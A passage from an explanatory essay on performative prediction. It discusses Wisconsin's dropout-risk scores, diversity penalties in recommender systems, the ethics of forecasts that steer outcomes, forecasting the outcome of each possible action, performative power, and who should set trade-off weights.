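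The scores were also badly calibrated. In groups where 80% of pupils actually graduated, the typical score was about 0.35 for White pupils and about 0.6 for non-White pupils. Help that raises graduation by five points could hardly explain such large gaps between scores and graduation rates. Schools that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at equal risk. A statewide measure of accuracy would not reveal this side effect.

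Wisconsin fitted its models to data on past pupils by ordinary loss minimisation, with no term for the effect of a label. It retrained them every year, but with a long delay. The 2020–21 model used pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and three of those five year groups had already received scores. If the labels helped high-risk pupils, those pupils would look safer in the records than they really were, and a later model might stop flagging similar pupils.

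A loss that counted graduations and the cost of help, like the one in the tutoring example, would have matched the system's purpose better. But Wisconsin would have needed to know how much a label helps each kind of pupil. The state advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but it did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The paper also cites an argument that building social preferences into a prediction can backfire if the final decision-makers disagree with those preferences and ignore the prediction. A penalised loss might then make the scores less accurate without helping anyone.

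More accuracy might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about individual pupils, such as test scores, improved predictions only slightly once the model included information about their school and district. They argue that choosing pupils by this local information alone would have raised graduation just as much, if help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using local information was "much more actionable", since it could direct money and training to whole schools. In Wisconsin, the shortage of effective help may have mattered more than any trade-off between accuracy and graduation.

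### Recommendations and the people who make content

Recommendation systems predict what each user will like and show the items with the highest scores. Creators who want to be seen have a reason to change their work to suit the predictions, and if they all do so, their work becomes more alike. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, add diversity to the training objective. The system chooses the numbers that represent each user's tastes so as to maximise

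ranking accuracy + λ × diversity of the recommended items.

The accuracy score is a standard measure that equals 1 when the most relevant items come first, in the right order. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the similarity between each pair of recommended items. It is 0 if all the items are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In effect, the diversity term is an externality penalty on similar content.

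The method depends on a formula for how creators react. Let x be the list of an item's features, scaled to length 1, and v the average taste, as the model represents it, of the users who might see the item. The creator moves the item in the direction of

v + 2αx,

where α measures how costly changes are. If α is small, the creator follows the audience, and if α is large, the item stays close to what it was.

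Suppose that two restaurants start with nothing in common, so their diversity is 1, and have the same audience, whose taste lies halfway between them. After one round, the formula gives a diversity of 0.03 with α = 0.1 and 0.71 with α = 2. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that when items can change without penalty, no model can stop two items with identical audiences from becoming the same. But if each item has at least one user the other doesn't have, and the system ignores accuracy, some model can make them completely different.

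Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp reviews covering 236 users and 1,520 restaurants. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the restaurants' reactions and used a neural network to estimate how much users would like the changed restaurants. They retrained the system ten times and compared several approaches.

When restaurants could change easily (α = 0.1), training for accuracy alone reduced diversity by about 40%. A common remedy is to reorder the finished list to show more varied items, but this helped only slightly because the restaurants themselves were becoming more alike. A system that rewarded the diversity of the current restaurants kept about 80% of the original diversity, but its accuracy fell by about 13%. A system that accounted for how the restaurants would react doubled the original diversity with the same loss of accuracy.

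As in the wine example, some of the benefit required almost no loss of accuracy. When Eilat and Rosenfeld set λ to keep accuracy at the level of ordinary training, the system that anticipated reactions still maintained diversity, and its test accuracy fell by at most 0.02. But when they removed the diversity term after five rounds, diversity dropped at once.

An externality penalty computed on existing data has no effect on ordinary retraining, but the simpler diversity term had some effect because the model determines which restaurants appear in the top ten. When changes were hard to make (α = 2), the simpler system eventually reached the same diversity, but more slowly, because the current restaurants were then a good guide to the next ones.

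These results show what the method can do if creators follow the formula. Real restaurant owners may not know what a system rewards, and they have other reasons to change a menu. The objective also scores accuracy before the restaurants change and diversity afterwards, so it does not measure how accurate the recommendations are after the change. A field test would have to compare different objectives on separate groups of creators and users, since creators who serve more than one group would respond to a mixture of objectives.

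### Penalties in deployed systems

None of these four cases is a documented example of a deployed system trained with an explicit externality penalty. The researchers describe the training of only one deployed system, Wisconsin's, which the state trained for accuracy. Eilat and Rosenfeld used an externality penalty, but only in simulations. Companies may use similar penalties without publishing them, so we can't tell from these cases how common the practice is.

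They also provide no field estimate of how much accuracy is lost for a given improvement in outcomes. The Wisconsin study comes closest, but it compares labels from models all trained with the same kind of loss. To measure the trade-off, a state could randomly assign districts either a model trained for accuracy or one trained with a penalty, then compare their prediction errors and graduation rates.

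## Should a forecaster steer at all, and who sets the weights?

Even if a state knew exactly how much accuracy it would lose for each extra graduate, it would still have to ask whether forecasters may make that trade. The case for letting them runs roughly as follows:

1. A widely read forecast affects what happens, whichever number the forecaster publishes.
2. Some of the possible effects are much worse than others.
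3. The forecaster can often tell in advance which forecast will have which effect.
4. People who can foresee a serious harm and prevent it at little cost should do so.

The case against starts with the readers:

1. People use a forecast because they take it to be the forecaster's best estimate.
2. A forecaster who changes the number for the sake of its effect gives them something else, usually without telling them.
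3. Readers, or the people they elect, should decide which effects are worth having.

Someone could accept all seven statements. They conflict only when the forecaster cannot prevent the harm without misstating the estimate or making a decision that belongs to others.

### Mitigation and appraisal

In 2023 the philosopher Donal Khosrowi contrasted two approaches, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Under mitigation, forecasters model how people will react to a forecast and adjust it so that it stays accurate afterward. Under appraisal, they accept that forecasts have effects and judge a model partly by whether those effects are good.

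The Covid-19 pandemic is the main test case. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* that a model from Imperial College London may have changed the epidemic it described by influencing scientific advice, government policy and people's behaviour. Many models at the time forecast exponential growth in cases, but cases often grew only linearly. Ortmann (2025) cites an analysis in *Performative Paternalism* that attributes much of this overestimate to people changing their behaviour after hearing the forecasts.

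These pandemic models did badly when measured by prediction error. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare them to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy way of life. If the patient changes habits, nobody faults the doctor for warning of a heart attack that never came. They consider the models' influence desirable because most people wanted to control the pandemic.

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Social distancing had harms as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagreed about whether it was worthwhile. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home settles that question for them while appearing only to report the science.

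Van Basshuysen and colleagues anticipated this worry. They hold that people may count a model's effects when they evaluate it in hindsight, but that modellers must not consider those effects when they build, choose or publish a model. This rules out deliberate exaggeration, but it gives no guidance to a forecaster who has to publish now. Ortmann adds that modellers who expect a harmful effect and deliberately ignore it are not innocent either. Evaluating effects in hindsight is also difficult, because defenders of any failed forecast can claim that it would have come true if nobody had listened. Checking that claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast.

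Mitigation avoids exaggeration, but it can do worse harm. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model of pneumonia deaths, based on a real study from Pittsburgh. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because these patients had done well, but they had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent them home.

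Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and that doctors admit a share of them equal to four times the predicted risk, so they admit everyone when the forecast is 25%. A forecast of 5% then leads to 21% dying. A forecaster who practises mitigation looks for the forecast that comes true, which is about 14%. Doctors then admit 56% of the patients, and 14% die. With a forecast of 25%, doctors would admit everyone and only 5% would die, but the forecast would be wrong by 20 points.

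A defender of mitigation can rightly reply that the 14% forecast misleads nobody. But Khosrowi points out that preferring accuracy is also choosing an outcome, which counts against the defender's further claim that modellers who aim only at accuracy keep their own values out of the forecast. Here, preferring accuracy leads to about nine more deaths per hundred patients than the inaccurate forecast would.

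Khosrowi finds both approaches unsatisfactory and proposes a principle he calls orthogonality, under which modellers should make choices they would still make if their views about the desirable outcome changed. An epidemiologist who favours strict measures and one who favours mild ones should therefore build the same model. This is a good test for hidden bias, but it cannot help the newspaper choose between its equally correct forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run.

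### When does steering require a false number?

An externality penalty can lead a forecaster to understate a risk on purpose. With a moderate weight on defaults, the lender in the earlier example announces 10% while expecting 15%. The newspaper announces about 3% while expecting 8% if it gives enough weight to avoiding a run. A reader who takes either number as an estimate will believe something the forecaster knows to be false.

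The newspaper could instead publish an honest forecast of 10%, which would be correct. Choosing 10% over the equally correct 90% lowers the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. Publishing the false 3% would lower it by less than two more. Almost all the benefit of steering in this case therefore comes from choosing between correct forecasts, and the first two objections on the readers' behalf do not apply to that choice.

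The forecast can still mislead subtly, because readers may take the 10% as a fact about the bank that would hold whatever the newspaper published, when the announcement itself helps keep the risk low. Ortmann considers it deceitful to present a self-fulfilling forecast as something nobody can change. The newspaper could add that the bank is safe as long as depositors stay calm, but that sentence might alarm some of them.

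The lender and the hospital are in a harder position because each has only one correct forecast. As long as a single number is used both to inform people and to make the decision, the outcome can be improved only by giving a false forecast.

Full disclosure turns the false forecast back into the honest one, and depositors lose very little by it. Suppose the newspaper prints 3% but explains that it really expects 8% and chose a low number to prevent panic. Depositors will now react to the 8%, which by the same response curve makes the chance of a run about 9%. Readers who work this out as well will end up at 10%, the honest forecast. A vaguer notice, such as one saying that the newspaper "takes public confidence into account", lets careful readers discount the number while others go on believing it.

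Disclosure has less effect when people react to how the forecaster uses a prediction. If borrowers default less because the lender charges them a lower rate, they will still default less after the lender discloses that the rate does not match their risk.

Steering can backfire when people discover it for themselves. In a hypothetical example by Zezulka and Genin, job centres in Graz reserve their best training courses for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. Modellers who want to help unemployed women label more of them as moderate risks, and at first this works. Then caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that the true risks are higher than the scores, and start reserving places for people with low scores, more of whom are men.

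Consent can make steering acceptable, but only some forecasters can obtain it. A patient can ask a doctor to put things as hopefully as possible. Thousands of depositors cannot each agree to a reassuring forecast, and a depositor who would prefer the real figure cannot opt out of what everybody else reads. Public authority sometimes takes the place of individual consent. Ortmann's example is a government that asks economists to design an auction. The economists' models change how bidders behave, but the economists work openly and on the government's instructions. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, also uses the design of such mechanisms to argue that changing the world is a proper purpose for some models. These designs can work without anyone believing a false number.

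Ortmann also defends some steering without consent. Ortmann's example is a model that treats climate policy as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe the model, they may give up on cooperation and make the model true. Once scientists learn this, they can keep using the model, say nothing or replace it, and each choice affects what governments do. Ortmann concludes that because scientists cannot avoid influencing the outcome, at least one of these choices must be justified even though nobody consented to it.

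The argument shows that silence is not neutral, but it does not justify saying something false. Ortmann's scientists choose between models that the evidence supports about equally well, much as the newspaper chooses between two correct forecasts. They could also explain the problem. Ortmann replies that this is not always practical, such as in the executive summary of a climate report, and that explaining it would amount to replacing the model anyway. But a sentence or two would fit in most summaries and would help governments judge for themselves.

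### Forecast each action, then choose

Zezulka and Genin think that both sides start from the wrong forecast. A statement such as "this patient is at high risk" can mean that the patient will probably die whatever the doctors do, or that the patient will probably die unless they act. An ordinary statistical model supports neither reading. It estimates

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

where D is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not, Y¹ is the outcome with treatment and Y⁰ the outcome without it. The model in effect guesses what the doctors will do and reports the result, although they are asking for the forecast in order to decide what to do.

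The remedy is to report the risk under each treatment. In the pneumonia example, the forecaster tells doctors that 25% of asthmatic patients die without intensive care and 5% die with it. Both numbers stay true whatever share of patients the doctors admit, and any doctor who reads them will see the case for admission. The forecaster no longer has to choose between the accurate 14% and the 25% that would lead doctors to save more lives, because that conflict arose from using one number to describe two situations.

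The lender can similarly forecast the default rate for each interest rate it might charge, then choose a rate openly. The weight λ then sets how much income the lender will give up to prevent a default, and no longer distorts a forecast. Setting that weight is an ordinary business or policy decision that others can question.

Separate forecasts also help people who disagree about the goal. Suppose Wallace, an unemployed worker, has an 80% chance of long-term unemployment without training and 60% with it, and Yara has a 50% chance without training and 25% with it. A caseworker who puts the neediest first would train Wallace, and one who wants the largest effect would train Yara. With all four numbers, they can see that the benefits differ by five points, and one of them may give way. If each caseworker had only a list of people to train, optimised for their own goal, they would know that the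 lists differed but not how much the difference mattered. Zezulka and Genin call forecasts "discourse-supportive" when people can use them to judge every option by one another's values as well as their own, and they count Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictors among such forecasts.

Sometimes the disagreement makes no practical difference. In earlier work with Swiss administrative records, Zezulka and Genin estimated how training would affect each unemployed person. Courses helped people at high risk of long-term unemployment the most, so giving them priority narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. This will not hold everywhere, and they cite evidence from randomised trials that the people at highest risk often do not benefit most.

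The method requires data on what happens under each action, which brings the difficulties seen in Wisconsin and the random trials. It also requires that the forecast affect only the choice of action. Zezulka and Genin name two ways this can fail. Doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and give worse care, or a patient may overhear a bad forecast and respond less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin consider these effects small if the people who choose the treatment do not provide it, and if patients do not see the forecast or hear it from someone tactful. Many hospitals would meet these conditions better than a school where the same teacher reads a pupil's score, requests a tutor and teaches the pupil all year.

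The separation fails completely when people react to the number itself. Ortmann imagines an economist who says, correctly, that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. No single customer can decide whether that happens, because it depends on what each expects the others to do. If the warning makes customers nervous, withdrawals by 5% might be enough to start a run, and the original statement would no longer be true. An election forecast has the same problem, since a voter who reads it is not choosing between the candidates' chances of winning.

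In such cases the announcement is the only action whose effects can be forecast. An editor can privately learn what would follow from printing each number, as in the scheme with two competing experts, but cannot print the whole list and let readers choose, because they would react to the list itself. The newspaper can, however, say in advance that it will print only forecasts it expects to come true and, if there are several, the one with the lowest chance of a run. Readers who know this rule can still rely on the number, and they can dispute the rule when no bank is in trouble.

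Pandemics fall between the two. A government deciding whether to close schools can use a forecast for each policy, as Winsberg and Harvard recommend. But the public hears the same figures and may stay at home before any school closes. Ortmann also cites a report that British epidemiologists sometimes moved from conditional forecasts to plain instructions when there was no time to deliberate. Such instructions are easier to defend than a slanted forecast because people can recognise them as advice.

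### Performative power

These questions matter only to the extent that a forecaster can influence people. In 2022, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced a measure of this influence called performative power, which is how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about by changing its algorithm. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* applies the term to scientific forecasts too. A prediction that a bank will fail has little performative power if few people hear and believe it.

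Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, and the firm can change the records of at most 2% of people, steering can lower its average loss by at most 0.02. Such a firm has little reason to do anything but fit its data better. A firm that can change 40% of the records might lower its average loss by up to 0.4, which could be far more than it would gain from any improvement in its model.

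Competition limits a forecaster's power over outcomes. If one of twenty lenders overestimates an applicant's risk and quotes a high rate, the applicant can borrow elsewhere, and the forecast will hardly affect whether they default. If there is only one lender, the applicant must pay the high rate or go without. The same error then does much more harm and is more likely to look correct in the lender's records.

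An experimenter could estimate an online search engine's performative power by swapping the first two results for randomly chosen users and counting how many clicks the swap changes. This would give a lower limit, since the company could rearrange the page much more drastically. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see a use for the concept in antitrust investigations, partly because the estimate would not require a definition of the market or access to the company's code.

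A firm with this much influence will steer by its own objective. A lender's loss function may count the money lost on a default but not the effect on the borrower's family, and a video service may count hours watched but not whether people are glad to have watched. Adding a penalty does not remove the problem if the firm chooses what the penalty covers and its weight. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender with a penalty lost 30% of its engagement, and a company that expected such a loss would have good reason to choose a smaller weight than its users would.

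Firms may gain even more if they show people one model and use another. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) study a bank that publishes simple lending criteria but uses different ones to decide, and an airline that advertises one price on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. Such an institution can always do at least as well as an honest one, because it can still use the model it published, and in general it can do better.

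The biased-coin example, retold as a story about loans, illustrates the gain. When μ and ε are both 0.2, the best single model has a squared error of 0.183. Suppose the bank instead tells one group of applicants that they are certain to repay and the other that they are certain not to, and both groups react according to the formula. Then 80% of the first group and 20% of the second repay. The bank privately predicts exactly those rates, and its squared error falls to 0.16. Under the honest stable model, 25% of the second group would have repaid, so the bank has improved its accuracy partly by discouraging people.

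Both the hospital and the bank separate the forecast from the decision, but the bank does so against the public's interest. The hospital gives its accurate forecasts to everyone who has to decide, while the bank keeps its accurate forecast to itself and uses a false one to change behaviour. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider firms that limit their own deception because they fear losing their reputation or their users. They find that these limits do not protect users enough, and argue for legal rules like those against misleading advertising. Their work is theoretical and experimental, so it shows that firms have an incentive to deceive but does not measure how many do.

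### Who sets the weights?

The operator of a system usually has the best data on how people react and can change the weight quickly. Letting the operator set the weight may be good enough where little is at stake and people can easily go elsewhere, as with a service that suggests recipes. The argument for this weakens as the operator's performative power grows, because the people who bear the side effects are then the least able to leave.

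A regulator has less reason to favour the firm's profits, and people can hold it to account through courts and elections. But it knows less than the firm about how borrowers respond, and the same λ can prevent many defaults at one lender and hardly any at another. A regulator would therefore do better to set limits on outcomes, such as a maximum default rate, and check them itself. It should also be wary of forecasts about its own government. A finance ministry that could put a weight on "public confidence" in economic forecasts would have a reason to make them more optimistic before an election.

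The people affected know things that the other two don't, such as how hard it is for them to satisfy a rule or how they feel about a recommendation. But they rarely agree, and the groups with the most time to attend consultations may not be the ones with the most to lose. Any way of combining their views needs a rule for adding up gains and losses, and different rules favour different people. Staff who apply the forecasts also have a claim to be heard. Zezulka and Genin defend caseworkers' discretion partly because hard cases benefit from argument between colleagues with different priorities, and a weight fixed in software would end that argument.

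Publishing the trade-off curve helps whoever sets the weight to choose better. A regulator could require a lender to report its default rate, its prediction error and the number of people it rejects for each of ten values of λ. The regulator could then see whether the lender had stopped just short of a weight that would prevent many defaults for a small loss of accuracy, and a borrowers' group could ask the lender to explain its choice. The curve is reliable only if people's reactions have been estimated well. Whoever draws the curve also decides which side effects to plot, so an outside body should be able to add others, such as the default rate in each district. Publishing the curve is less suitable when the public reacts directly to the forecast, because readers who knew how far a newspaper had adjusted its forecast to influence them could correct for it.

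For decisions about loans, treatment or school support, it is probably best to divide the work. Modellers forecast the outcome of each action as accurately as they can and publish the curve. A body that answers to the people affected then chooses the point on it and gives its reasons. Khosrowi has suggested institutions that separate modelling from political decisions in this way. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) assign new responsibilities to developers, the organisations that use their systems, regulators and policy-makers.

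Few organisations could go through such a procedure for every model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* sorts models by rating each use as low, medium or high on two scales, strength and impact. Strength is how far the model changes the data it later learns from or is judged on, and impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. An organisation can use the nine-cell grid to decide how much monitoring, technical correction and human oversight a model needs. The impact scale counts only harm or benefit that comes from the prediction's influence. A rainfall forecast may matter a great deal to farmers, but it scores low on impact because it does not change the rain.

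A music service whose suggestions quickly change what people play might rate high on strength and low on impact, and it could reasonably retrain its model every night without anyone's approval. A hospital that uses survival predictions to decide when to withhold treatment rates high on impact, even if it uses the model for only a few patients. Nightly retraining would be dangerous there, because it would confirm self-fulfilling errors and ignore any weight the hospital put on deaths. Someone has to choose that weight and check what happened to patients under the old model before the hospital replaces it.
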